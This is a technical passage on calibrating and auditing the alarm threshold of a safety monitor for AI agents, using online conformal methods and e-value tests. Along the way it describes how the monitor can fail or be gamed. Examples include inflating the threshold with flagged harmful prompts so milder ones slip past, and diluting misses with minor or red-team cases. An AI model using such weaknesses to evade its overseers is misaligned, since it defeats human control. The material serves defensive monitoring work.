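When unsafe episodes are rarer than α, τ can rise until the monitor raises no alarms. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is unsafe, α is 1% and γ is 0.005. Each check without a miss raises τ by 0.00005, and each miss lowers it by 0.00495. Even if the monitor misses every unsafe episode, τ gains about 0.045 per 1,000 checks. Starting from 0.40, it passes 1 within about 13,300 checks, and the alarms stop. The monitor then misses every unsafe episode but still meets the 1% target, because those misses are only 0.1% of checks.

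Meanwhile τ keeps rising, reaching about 45 after a million checks. If every episode from then on were unsafe, the monitor would miss about 9,000 in a row before τ fell back to 1. Its total misses would still be just under 1% of all checks.

The remedy is to update only on episodes that the operator knows to be unsafe, as the threshold rule in the previous section does. On those episodes, a monitor that flags nothing always has a loss of 1 and one that flags everything always has a loss of 0, so the theorem's conditions hold again and the rule controls the false-negative rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that look for misbehaviour, also calculates its miss rate over unsafe cases only.

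Updating on a subset of cases is an established technique. The classification algorithm in *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) updates its threshold only after cases it has selected for a prediction. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) updates only when the outcome becomes known. Its error accounting therefore covers only those rounds, and according to the paper, extending it to the others requires an assumption about how outcomes become known. This gap is serious for a monitor because a miss may never be discovered.

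An operator who wants to limit total misses can convert between the overall miss rate and the false-negative rate. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for a robot that warns before it enters an unsafe state. If a share β of runs are unsafe and the warning system misses at most a share ε of those, the probability that a run becomes unsafe without warning is at most εβ. If one run in 1,000 is unsafe, limiting misses to one per 100,000 runs requires a false-negative rate of at most 1%. The conversion is only as reliable as the estimate of β, and β rises when attackers make more attempts.

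### What one percentage point costs

When updates happen only on unsafe cases, N in the bound (1 + γ)/(γN) is the number of unsafe cases. Setting the bound to 0.01 and solving for N gives the number of unsafe cases after which the observed miss rate is certain to be within one percentage point of the target.

| Step size γ | Unsafe cases needed | Total checks, if 1 in 1,000 is unsafe | Time at 10,000 checks a week | Time at a million checks a day |
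|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20,100 | 20.1 million | about 39 years | about 20 days |
| 0.05 | 2,100 | 2.1 million | about 4 years | about 2 days |

For a small deployment, the guarantee has little practical use at either step size. Even a margin of one percentage point is coarse if the target is 1%, since the observed rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2%. A target of 0.1% with a margin of 0.1 points requires ten times as many cases.

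A fixed threshold requires far fewer unsafe cases. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tuned warning systems for drivers and for a robotic gripper, with a method that can achieve a false-negative rate of ε with as few as 1/ε data points. For a 1% rate, that is about 100 unsafe cases, compared with 2,100 or 20,100 for the adaptive method. But the fixed threshold's guarantee holds only if future unsafe situations resemble the calibration data, while the adaptive method's holds for every possible sequence, including those an attacker designs. On ordinary data, the adaptive method's miss rate usually settles much sooner than its bound requires, as it did in the share-price and election tests.

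*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem of slow adjustment in a simulation of a robot crossing a busy area. It uses a similar rule to adjust how strongly the robot avoids pedestrians. The robot crossed without touching anyone when the step size was large enough, but when it was very small, the penalty for coming close to people hardly grew during the crossing and the robot collided with them. A long-run guarantee holds for both step sizes, but one crossing is too short for it to help.

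An operator might try to speed things up by feeding the monitor unsafe test cases written by a red team. The bound then applies to the miss rate over real and artificial cases combined. If only one unsafe case in ten is real, the monitor could miss 10% of the real ones and still have a combined miss rate of 1%.

### A ceiling on the threshold

The guarantee is two-sided, so if a monitor misses less often than α, its threshold rises until it misses more, as the previous section showed. This is useful for prediction intervals, because intervals that are right too often are wider than necessary. Gui and colleagues enforce both limits explicitly. Whenever one more success would take the error count below its lower limit, their rule forces an error by outputting an empty prediction set. A monitor following the same rule would deliberately let an episode through because it had missed too few.

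An attacker can also exploit the upward drift. With α = 1% and γ = 0.05, each caught episode raises τ by 0.0005. Someone who submits 600 blatantly harmful prompts that the monitor catches raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.70 and can then get prompts that score 0.65 past the monitor.

A ceiling c on the threshold prevents this. On each unsafe case the rule becomes

τ(t+1) = min(c, τ(t) + γ(α − miss(t))),

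with a starting threshold τ(1) no higher than c. Taking the minimum can only lower the result, so every update satisfies

τ(t+1) ≤ τ(t) + γ(α − miss(t)).

Adding these inequalities over N unsafe cases, M of them missed, gives τ(N+1) ≤ τ(1) + γ(αN − M), or

M ≤ αN + (τ(1) − τ(N+1))/γ.

The ceiling changes nothing near 0, so τ still cannot fall to −γ(1−α) or below. Therefore

M < αN + τ(1)/γ + (1 − α).

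This result keeps the upper bound from the earlier guarantee but not the lower bound. A monitor that catches everything stays at the ceiling and continues to do so.

Lekeufack and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for decisions in general. Their theorem requires a safe setting but not one that always fails. It also covers systems in which the safe setting takes time to work, such as a robot that cannot change course at once. The average loss over K steps at the safe setting must be at most the target, and K replaces the last term in the bound. If a new threshold takes effect late, for example, the monitor may miss one more unsafe case after τ reaches 0. With a target of 1%, K must then be 100, because one miss in fewer than 100 cases is more than 1%. A short delay thus adds about 100 misses to the permitted total.

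A natural ceiling for τ is the threshold from the original calibration, 0.40 in the running example. The monitor is then never laxer than the fixed one it replaces, and the bound on misses is tighter. With α = 1% and γ = 0.005, misses can exceed 1% of unsafe cases by at most 81, so the miss rate is guaranteed to be at most 2% after about 8,100 unsafe cases instead of 20,100. With γ = 0.05, this takes about 900 cases instead of 2,100. Because τ never exceeds 0.40, these figures also hold when counting from any later point. The longest possible run of misses at γ = 0.005 falls from 203 to 81.

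In the two-target monitor described earlier, each threshold needs its own ceiling. Without a ceiling, the threshold not in use can rise indefinitely, so it offers no protection if the other later rises.

A ceiling on the threshold can cause unnecessary false alarms. If the monitor improves, or attacks become easier to spot, the operator might be able to raise the threshold well above 0.40 without exceeding the permitted miss rate, but the ceiling prevents that until someone recalibrates it.

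For stable data, Gui and colleagues have worked out how far the lower limit makes a method depart from the ideal predictor described in the previous section. They run the two side by side and count the steps on which only one of them makes an error. If the running number of errors must stay within a constant distance of αT on both sides, this count grows in proportion to T, whatever the method. With only the upper limit, it can grow as slowly as the square root of T, which is the rate for learning a threshold from data with no long-run guarantee. They reach this rate by using the calibrated threshold until one more error would break the limit, and then giving the fully cautious answer. A monitor built this way would use its ordinary threshold most of the time and raise an alarm on everything whenever one more miss would break the limit.

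### Judging whole episodes

An agent may take dozens of actions in one episode, so the operator has to decide whether to count misses per action or per episode. Counting per action can be misleading. Suppose an agent takes 99 harmful actions in one episode, all of which the monitor flags, and a single harmful action in another, which the monitor misses. The miss rate is 1% per action but 50% per episode.

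Schirmer and colleagues used an episode-level loss, which is 1 if an unsafe sequence ends without an alarm and 0 otherwise. With this loss, they calibrated a fixed threshold on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant incorrect. The miss rate stayed at the chosen level, but low miss rates came with many false alarms. To their knowledge, no earlier tool for monitoring language models offered any guarantee on missed detections.

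An operator using Rolling RC can choose among several episode-level losses. Suppose an agent plans 20 actions, of which the 8th, 12th and 15th are harmful. An alarm stops the agent before it carries out the flagged action.

| Loss | Alarm at action 8 | Alarm at action 13 | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if no alarm is raised | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if any harmful action is carried out | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of harmful actions carried out | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

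All three satisfy the theorem's conditions, provided that τ changes only after an episode ends. The right choice depends on how the harm arises. If an agent needs five steps to steal a file and one alarm is enough to stop it, the loss in the top row is appropriate. A monitor that misses each step with probability 30% would miss all five only 0.24% of the time if the errors were independent, although a disguise that works on one step will often work on the others. If every harmful action does damage by itself, a single miss is a failure. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) counts errors in this stricter way, so an agent's run fails if any step does. With 20 steps and an independent 1% chance of error at each, about 18% of runs fail.

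Some plausible losses violate the conditions. Schirmer and colleagues measure how late an alarm comes as the step that triggers it divided by the length of the sequence. By this measure, the fixed-threshold monitors in their mathematics test flagged incorrect solutions about halfway through. The measure would fail as a loss for Rolling RC when episodes are short. In a three-turn conversation, even an alarm at the first turn gives a loss of 1/3, so no threshold brings the loss below a target of 5%, and a run of such conversations would push τ down without limit. Counting only the turns completed before the alarm solves the problem, because an alarm at the first turn then has a loss of 0.

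Weighting misses by severity creates another problem, because many minor cases can dilute the serious ones in the average loss. An operator might assign a loss of 1 to a missed password theft and 0.04 to a missed breach of a minor rule. If 95% of unsafe episodes are minor breaches, a monitor that misses all of them and nothing else has an average loss of 0.038, which is within a target of 0.05. Each of these misses also raises τ, because its loss is below the target. The ceiling stops that rise, but serious cases still need a separate limit.

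Episode-level losses also make the guarantee slower to take effect. A 50-action run by an agent yields one update instead of up to 50, and the figures of 2,100 and 20,100 in the table above then refer to unsafe episodes instead of unsafe cases.

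## 2022 to 2025: how fast the threshold should move

A larger step size γ lets the threshold τ follow a change sooner, but it also makes τ move more when nothing has changed. Suppose a new kind of attack lowers the scores of all unsafe cases by 0.05, and the target α is 1%. With γ = 0.005, each miss lowers τ by 0.00495, so it takes at least 11 misses to lower τ by 0.05, compared with 2 when γ = 0.05.

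The time this takes depends on how often the monitor misses in the meantime. Suppose that, near the right threshold, adding 0.05 to τ adds one percentage point to the chance of missing an unsafe case. Under that assumption, the attack raises the chance from 1% to 2%. At 200 unsafe cases a week, the rule closes half the gap, on average, in about three and a half weeks with the small step (690 unsafe cases) and about two and a half days with the large one (70 cases).

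In quiet periods the small step does better. It keeps the chance of a miss within about 0.2 percentage points of 1% most of the time, while with the large step the chance typically deviates by about 0.7 points. With the large step, each miss also lowers τ by 0.05, which adds false alarms until 99 catches have raised it again.

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) reports the same trade-off for ACI on forecasts of Amazon's share price, with a 90% coverage target. With a step size of 0.005, coverage oscillated noticeably around 90%. With a step size of 0.1, it stayed very close to 90%, but ACI often achieved this with infinitely wide intervals, which correspond to a monitor that raises an alarm on everything.

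*Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule that also takes into account how far the threshold was from the score. It proves that the rule can allow at most one error in any 1/α consecutive cases, or one in any 100 for α = 1%. But at that target, the guarantee requires a step size more than 200 times the range of the scores. After a single miss, such a monitor would raise an alarm on practically everything until it had caught about 99 more unsafe cases.

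### Pinball loss and regret

To compare step sizes during deployment, an operator needs a measure of how good a threshold was on each case, and a plain hit or miss is too coarse. The usual choice is the pinball loss. For an unsafe case with score s, it is

(1 − α)(τ − s) if τ is above s (a miss),

α(s − τ) if τ is at or below s (a catch).

At α = 1%, the pinball loss is 0.099 when the threshold is 0.10 above the score and 0.001 when it is 0.10 below. Over many cases, the fixed threshold with the lowest total loss has 1% of the unsafe scores below it. The slope of the loss is 1 − α after a miss and −α after a catch, so the ordinary update moves τ downhill by γ times the slope. Gibbs and Candès recognised in 2021 that their rule was this form of gradient descent.

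Regret is the total pinball loss of the thresholds a method used, minus the total loss of the best single threshold, chosen in hindsight. A method has "no regret" if its regret per case shrinks to zero or below as the number of cases grows.

### Several step sizes at once

The right step size isn't known in advance, so in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès run several in parallel and use the data to choose among them. They call this method dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI). Their experiments used eight step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, each about double the one before.

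Applied to a monitor, DtACI would run eight copies of the update rule, each with its own threshold, and the monitor would use a weighted average of the eight thresholds. When the operator learns that an episode was unsafe, DtACI multiplies each copy's weight by exp(−η · loss), where the loss is the pinball loss of that copy's threshold and η sets how strongly losses count. It then takes a small share σ of the total weight and spreads it evenly over the copies. Each copy then moves its threshold according to whether it would have missed the episode. The operator can check this for all eight because the score and the label are known.

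With the settings Gibbs and Candès recommend for a 10% target, η is about 2.8 and σ is 0.001. A copy that missed by 0.10 loses 22% of its weight, and one that caught the case with 0.10 to spare loses 3%. The redistributed share keeps every copy's weight above a minimum, so a step size that has been useless for months can take over quickly after a shift.

Gibbs and Candès tested this in a simulation where the data jumped back and forth by small amounts, then by amounts twenty times larger, then by small amounts again. They compared DtACI with AgACI, an earlier method by Margaux Zaffran and colleagues that weights old and recent losses similarly. AgACI was slow to increase its average step when the large jumps began and never reduced it after they ended, which led to large coverage errors in the last phase. DtACI adjusted its step in both directions. When the data did not change, AgACI was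 slightly better.

Gibbs and Candès also repeated their share-price test with both ways of scoring errors. In 2021, plain ACI had needed a different step size for each, but DtACI kept coverage over 500-day windows near 90% with the same settings for both. Its deviations were almost exactly as large as independent errors would produce, which left little room for improvement on those four stocks.

The guarantee covers all windows of one length, which the operator chooses in advance (Gibbs and Candès used 500 steps). Within any window of k steps, DtACI's average pinball loss can exceed that of an ideal, moving sequence of settings by at most the sum of two terms. One shrinks roughly as √(log k / k), and the other is proportional to √(V/k), where V is the total distance the ideal settings move during the window. The operator doesn't need to know V to run the method. Turning this bound into a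 statement about the probability of error requires assuming that the scores are spread out without gaps and that the error probability changes smoothly with the setting.

DtACI loses the exact long-run guarantee. Each copy's miss rate approaches α, but the monitor uses the averaged threshold, and its miss rate is not the average of the copies' miss rates. Gibbs and Candès prove that the error rate still converges to α if η and σ shrink to zero over time, but shrinking them makes the method slower to react. With constant η and σ, they observed a small bias, which they considered unimportant in practice. A bias of half a percentage point would hardly matter at their 10% target, but at a 1% target it would mean 50% more misses than the operator asked for.

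### All window lengths at once

An operator may not know whether to worry about bad days or bad months. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to choose a window length. Its method, SAOCP, starts a new copy of an update rule at every step and gives it a limited lifetime. In the simplest version, the lifetime is the largest power of two that divides the starting step. A copy started at step 96 runs for 32 steps, one started at step 97 runs for one step, and one started at step 128 runs for 128 steps. At most steps, several copies run at once, but at a power of two, such as step 128, only the newest is running. No more than 13 copies run at once during the first 10,000 steps.

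Each copy starts from the threshold last in use and takes large steps at first and smaller ones later. After a sudden shift, the newest copies have been updated only on data from after the shift. Their weight grows if their losses are lower than the combined threshold's.

For scores between 0 and 1, the regret in every window of k steps, for all k at once, is at most 15√(k(log T + 1)), where T is the total number of steps. "Strongly adaptive" refers to this property. The dependence on k is close to the best possible, but the constant is large. With T = 10,000, the bound is uninformative for windows shorter than about 2,300 steps, because it exceeds the largest possible loss in them.

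The bound also limits regret, not the error rate. For coverage in every window, Bhatnagar and colleagues need assumptions about the distribution of the scores, and the result weakens the more the ideal threshold moves within the window. Their assumption-free results for long-run coverage are weaker than ACI's. For example, when one copy runs alone for the whole period, its coverage error shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/4), compared with 1/T for ACI.

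In their largest experiment, they forecast 4,227 daily time series with a coverage target of 90%. For each series, they recorded the worst coverage error over any 20 consecutive steps of a 120-step test, then averaged these errors across all series. The table gives the results for two forecasting models, Prophet and gradient-boosted trees.

| Method | Prophet | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction, recalibrated on all past data | 0.614 | 0.466 |
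| DtACI, adjusting the error level | 0.397 | 0.308 |
| DtACI, adjusting the interval width directly | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| SAOCP | 0.172 | 0.213 |

Even a perfect predictor with independent 10% errors would score about 0.13 on this measure, because some stretches of 20 steps contain several errors by chance. SAOCP with Prophet comes fairly close to that score. But most of the improvement over the original DtACI came from adjusting the interval width directly, and the strongly adaptive method added less. A monitor that moves τ itself already makes this kind of direct adjustment.

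### Low regret and a correct miss rate

*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows with a small example that low regret does not ensure the right miss rate, even though the update rule is gradient descent on the pinball loss. In a version for a monitor with α = 1%, the scores of unsafe cases alternate between 0.5 and 0.9, while the threshold alternates between 0.501 and 0.901. The monitor misses every case, but only by 0.001, so its average pinball loss is about 0.001. The best fixed threshold is 0.5, which catches everything but has an average loss of 0.002 because it is 0.4 below every second score. The monitor's loss is lower, so its regret is negative.

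A monitor can also have the correct miss rate but high regret. For example, it could ignore the scores, raise an alarm on every case until it had caught 99 unsafe ones, and then raise none until it had missed one. Its miss rate would be exactly 1%, but its regret would grow in proportion to the number of cases. Bhatnagar and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a method should have low regret as well as correct coverage.

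Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, identified gradient equilibrium as the property that does correspond to correct coverage. A sequence of settings is in gradient equilibrium if the average slope of the loss, measured at the settings actually used, tends to zero. For the pinball loss, the slope is miss(t) − α, so gradient equilibrium means exactly that the long-run miss rate is α.

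Gradient descent with a constant step size reaches this equilibrium under weak conditions. The proof uses the same telescoping sum as the one for ACI, but applies to many other loss functions too. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that equilibrium holds if and only if the setting grows more slowly than the number of steps. By contrast, the usual no-regret guarantees for gradient descent require steps that shrink over time.

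Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low regret implies coverage if the data are independent draws from one fairly smooth distribution and the method sets its threshold without looking at the current input. For arbitrary sequences they use a stricter notion, swap regret. A method has low swap regret if, for each threshold it used, replacing every use of that threshold with any other single value would not have reduced its loss much. Under smoothness conditions, this is equivalent to having the right error rate at each threshold separately. A monitor with that property could not offset a lax period at τ = 0.70 with a strict one at τ = 0.10.

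In 2022, Osbert Bastani and colleagues argued that ACI might reach the right average error rate by swinging between settings that were too strict and too lax. Gibbs and Candès checked this for DtACI by grouping the days in their share-price test by the error level in use. In most groups coverage was almost exactly 90%, which is evidence against the objection, at least for those stocks. The method Bastani's group proposed guarantees the right error rate at each threshold, but in the same test it hardly adapted to shifts and often performed no better than a fixed level.

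### Conformal PID control

DtACI and SAOCP improve the choice of threshold but weaken the long-run guarantee. Conformal PID control can restore it. The name comes from proportional-integral-derivative controllers, the standard feedback devices of industrial engineering. For a monitor, the rule is

τ(t+1) = f(t+1) − r(E(t)).

Here E(t) is the number of excess misses so far, or misses minus α times the number of unsafe cases. The function r turns this running total into a correction, which is the integral part. The term f(t+1) can be any threshold computed from past data. It can include the ordinary update after the latest error (the proportional part) and a second model's forecast of the next right threshold (in place of the derivative part).

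The proof requires only that the correction r be large enough to push τ to 0 or below once E reaches some limit c. The monitor then catches the next unsafe case, so E can never exceed c + 1, and the total number of misses is at most αN + c + 1. The bound holds for any f that stays within the range of the scores, so an operator can let DtACI or SAOCP supply f without losing the limit on misses.

In the ordinary update rule, r is a straight line whose slope is the step size γ, so γ determines both the everyday movement of the threshold and the worst-case number of misses. A curved r allows the two to be set separately. One example is r(E) = 0.02 · tan(18° · E), which becomes infinite at E = 5. Here r is set to 0 when E is negative, so that the threshold never rises just to bring the miss rate up to α. One excess miss lowers τ by 0.006, about as much as a miss does with γ = 0.005. Three lower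 it by 0.03 and four by 0.06. At five, the monitor flags everything. With α = 1%, the miss rate is guaranteed to be at most 2% after about 600 unsafe cases, compared with 900 for the capped monitor with γ = 0.05 in the previous section. However, a monitor that reaches the limit may have to catch as many as 100 unsafe cases before it stops flagging everything. E also stays close to the limit if f does not follow a lasting shift.

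In their experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues also used a tangent, but with a limit that grows as N/log N, almost as fast as the number of cases, N. The guaranteed margin therefore shrinks only as 1/log N, so it is a third smaller at a million cases than at 10,000. That is far too slow for a monitor with a 1% target, which would need a limit that is fixed or grows slowly.

The main test of PID control used four-week-ahead forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California from late 2020 to late 2022. The forecasts came from the combined model that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications, and the target was 80% coverage. In one ten-week stretch of the first winter, the model's own intervals missed the true number eight times, compared with three times under PID control. The forecasting component of PID control had learned from the model's errors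 in other states, where the same wave was under way.

Over the full two years, the original intervals contained the true number 82% of the time, so the long-run average did not reveal the ten bad weeks. PID control raised this figure to 86% but made the intervals 37% wider on average, so some of the improvement may come simply from the extra width. Angelopoulos and colleagues also warn that a forecasting component can do harm when the errors follow no pattern, because it then only adds noise. An operator with many deployments could still copy the idea by lowering the threshold in all of them when a new attack appears in one.

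Which PID settings to use may matter less than whether to use PID at all. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, tested 343 combinations of settings on one simulated series with a 90% coverage target, and all had coverage between 90.1% and 90.9%. Weighting the 343 controllers by their recent performance, much as DtACI weights step sizes, reduced the average interval width from 0.360 for a standard setting to 0.352.

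### What a window guarantee gives a monitor

The plain update rule already bounds the miss rate over any window, because the telescoping argument behind the bound can start at any step. In any window of 500 unsafe cases, the miss rate is within about 40 percentage points of the target when γ = 0.005 and within about 4 points when γ = 0.05.

The argument is weaker when a method adjusts several numbers at once, because gradient descent can then let them keep drifting outward. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026) found a way to avoid this problem in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*. In Blackwell approachability (1956), a player in a repeated game tries to steer the average of several payoffs into a target region, whatever the opponent does. Lee and colleagues prove that any algorithm for this problem can be converted into one for gradient equilibrium, and the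 reverse, with the same rate of error up to a constant. They could therefore use strongly adaptive methods from regret theory to bound the equilibrium error in all windows at once. With the pinball loss, that error is the gap between the miss rate and its target, so the bound applies directly to misses, without the assumptions about scores that Bhatnagar and colleagues needed.

Controlling the miss rate over a window still controls only an average. At α = 1%, a window of 500 unsafe cases allows five misses and lasts two and a half weeks at 200 unsafe cases a week. All five misses could happen on one afternoon, come from one attacker or involve the most dangerous type of request. Shortening the window soon stops making sense, because a 1% target allows only a fifth of a miss in 20 cases. Even a monitor that misses each unsafe case with probability exactly 1% will miss eight or more in about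 13% of 500-case windows, so a bad window alone is weak evidence that anything has changed.

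## 2021 to 2026: e-values that signal when the miss rate is too high

An operator who sees a bad window has to decide whether the monitor has got worse or the result is just bad luck. Checking more often makes this harder, because each check is another chance to mistake bad luck for deterioration. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with simulated coin tosses and a standard confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that rate at any single sample size, but when they recomputed it as the data came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks keeps that share within 10%, but makes the test much less sensitive.

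E-values allow a test to be checked repeatedly without inflating its false-positive rate. The methods in this section use them to test whether the monitor's miss rate is above the target α, and do not adjust the threshold τ. "Alarm" still means that the monitor has flagged an episode, while "warning" means that the test has signaled that the miss rate is too high.

### Betting against the monitor

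The test keeps the accounts of an imaginary gambler who doubts the monitor. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on every labelled unsafe case:

W(t) = W(t−1) · (1 + λ(miss(t) − α)).

Here λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/α. A miss multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(1−α), and a catch multiplies it by 1 − λα. The upper limit on λ keeps the wealth from becoming negative. The gambler may change λ from case to case based on earlier results, but must choose it before seeing the next result. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this formula for any loss between 0 and 1.

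With α = 5% and λ = 2.105, each miss triples the wealth and each catch reduces it by about 10.5%. The table shows this bet applied to the ten unsafe cases from the 2021 section, once with the threshold fixed at 0.40 and once with the threshold that moved after each case.

| Unsafe case | Fixed threshold | Wealth | Moving threshold | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | catch | 0.9 | catch | 0.9 |
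| 2 | catch | 0.8 | catch | 0.8 |
| 3 | miss | 2.4 | miss | 2.4 |
| 4 | catch | 2.1 | catch | 2.1 |
| 5 | miss | 6.4 | miss | 6.4 |
| 6 | catch | 5.8 | catch | 5.8 |
| 7 | miss | 17.3 | catch | 5.2 |
| 8 | catch | 15.5 | catch | 4.6 |
| 9 | miss | 46.4 | miss | 13.9 |
| 10 | miss | 139.3 | catch | 12.4 |

An operator who accepts a 5% chance of a false warning gives a warning when the wealth reaches 20. The wealth for the fixed-threshold monitor passes 20 at the ninth case, while the wealth for the moving-threshold monitor does not reach it.

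### Why false warnings are rare

Let p(t) be the probability that the monitor misses unsafe case t, given everything that happened before it. The expected wealth after that case, again given the past, is

W(t−1) · (1 + λ(p(t) − α)).

If p(t) is at most α, this is at most W(t−1). So as long as the monitor's miss rate doesn't exceed the target, the gambler's wealth is not expected to grow under any betting strategy. Mathematicians call a process with this property a supermartingale.

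Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a limit on false warnings. If a supermartingale starts at 1 and is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ. Stopping means setting λ to 0, so the expected wealth is still at most 1. If the probability that the wealth had reached 1/δ after some number of cases were greater than δ, the expected wealth would be greater than δ · 1/δ = 1, which is a contradiction. The bound holds for any number of cases, so it also holds if the test runs forever.

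The rule is therefore to warn when the wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of ever giving a false warning. The operator can check after every case or once a month, and can stop or continue for any reason.

*Differentially Private E-Values* (Csillag and Mesquita, 2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative random quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The gambler's wealth after a fixed number of cases is an e-value. The running record of that wealth is an e-process, because its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time. The reciprocal of an e-value is a p-value, so a wealth of 20 corresponds to p = 0.05. Multiplying e-values from independent data gives another e-value, and so does averaging e-values, even if they depend on each other in unknown ways. Researchers have also used e-processes to choose thresholds and to raise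 alarms inside a single conversation.

The hypothesis is only that the chance of a miss, given the past, never exceeds α. The proof does not assume that cases are independent or come from a fixed source, so attackers can watch the monitor and adapt, and the operator can change τ between cases.

### How long a warning takes

Suppose the monitor really misses 15% of unsafe cases, against a target of 5%. Because the wealth is a product, its logarithm grows by a steady average amount per case:

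0.15 · ln(1 + 0.95λ) + 0.85 · ln(1 − 0.05λ).

This is largest at λ = 2.105, the bet in the table, where it equals 0.0703. For wealth to reach 20, its logarithm must reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the gambler needs about 3.0/0.0703 ≈ 43 unsafe cases on average. The true average is closer to 48, because the last miss triples the wealth and usually takes it well above 20. Runs vary widely in length, with one in three taking 50 cases or more and nearly one in ten taking more than 100.

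The same calculation for other miss rates, with α and δ both at 5%, gives:

| True miss rate | Best fixed bet λ | Unsafe cases before a warning, ln 20 divided by growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.21 | about 3,000 |
| 10% | 1.05 | about 145 |
| 15% | 2.11 | about 43 |
| 30% | 5.26 | about 9 |

A warning takes more data when the target miss rate is low. If the target is 1% and the monitor misses 2% of unsafe cases, a warning takes roughly 800 unsafe cases with the best bet, or four weeks at 200 a week.

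The operator doesn't know the true miss rate, and a badly chosen bet can fail to detect that it is too high. With λ = 2.105, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average only if the miss rate is above 9.2%. If a monitor with a 5% target misses 8%, the wealth will probably shrink toward zero without triggering a warning. One remedy is to divide the starting wealth equally among the four bets in the table. The total is an average of four e-processes, so the limit on false warnings still holds. The best of the four bets has to multiply its starting wealth by at most 80 instead of 20, which raises the estimated number of cases needed to detect a 15% miss rate from 43 to no more than 62.

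Another way is to learn the bet from the data. Timans and colleagues set

λ = (m − α) / (v + (m − α)²),

where m and v are the mean and variance of the losses so far. They bet nothing when m is at or below α, and never more than 1/(2α). The formula approximates the bet with the fastest growth, but for rare losses it is cautious. In the 15% example, even with the correct m and v, it gives a bet of 0.73, and a warning takes about 67 cases on average instead of 48.

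A long good period also delays the warning. If the monitor misses exactly 5% of 1,000 unsafe cases, a gambler who keeps betting 2.105 is typically left with about 10⁻²² of the original wealth. When the miss rate then jumps to 15%, the wealth takes about 720 cases just to get back to 1. Timans and colleagues show more generally that, in the worst case, the delay grows in proportion to the length of the good period. Betting nothing while the record is good avoids most of the loss, but betting then resumes only after the average m rises above α.

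Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to avoid this by starting a new test at every case and warning as soon as any test reaches the limit. After a change, the test that began at that moment carries no old losses. The guarantee is different, because with so many tests a false warning will eventually come. A 1971 theorem by Gary Lorden ensures that this takes at least 1/δ cases on average. The earlier δ of 5% would allow a false warning every 20 cases, so the limit has to be much higher. At 200 unsafe cases a week, a limit of 20,000 means at most one false warning in about two years on average. Detecting a rise to 15% then takes at most about 146 cases on average, however long the monitor had been working well.

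### What a warning does not prevent

Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever giving a false warning about the monitor, but it doesn't limit how many unsafe episodes the monitor misses. At a 15% miss rate, a warning takes 48 cases on average, by which time the monitor has missed about seven unsafe episodes. The absence of a warning also isn't good evidence that the monitor meets its target, since a monitor with three times the permitted miss rate has a one-in-three chance of going 49 cases without one.

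Timans and colleagues point out that Rolling Risk Control, the 2022 method that adjusts a threshold after each loss, adds up loss minus target, as the betting test does. It uses the sum to move the threshold, whereas the test uses it to decide when to give a warning. The two approaches can therefore interfere with each other. With the fixed bet of 2.105, a warning after N unsafe cases requires about 2.5 + 0.042N misses beyond the αN permitted. A monitor whose threshold has a ceiling of 0.40 and a step size of 0.05 never has more than nine excess misses, so after about 155 unsafe cases the test can no longer give a warning, even if the monitor's scores have become useless.

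The deterioration then shows up in the threshold, which stays low, and in the number of false alarms. An operator who uses an adaptive threshold should also test the false-alarm rate. The same betting formula works, with a loss of 1 for each safe episode the monitor flags and a separate target for that loss.

### Harmful shifts and harmless ones

Earlier tests for distribution shift reacted to any change in the data, including the many that leave a model's accuracy intact. To warn only of harmful changes, Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed testing whether a model's risk, meaning its expected loss, has risen by more than a tolerance the operator sets in advance.

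In their procedure, the operator first computes an upper bound on the original risk from a labelled sample collected before deployment. During deployment, the operator computes a lower bound on the current risk and updates it as labels arrive. The operator gets a warning when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The lower bound has to hold at all times at once, which makes it part of a confidence sequence. One way to build such a sequence is to bet against every possible value of the risk in parallel and keep each value until the gambler betting against it reaches the limit. If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of ever giving a false warning is at most 5%. An operator with a fixed target α can skip the upper bound and compare the lower bound with α.

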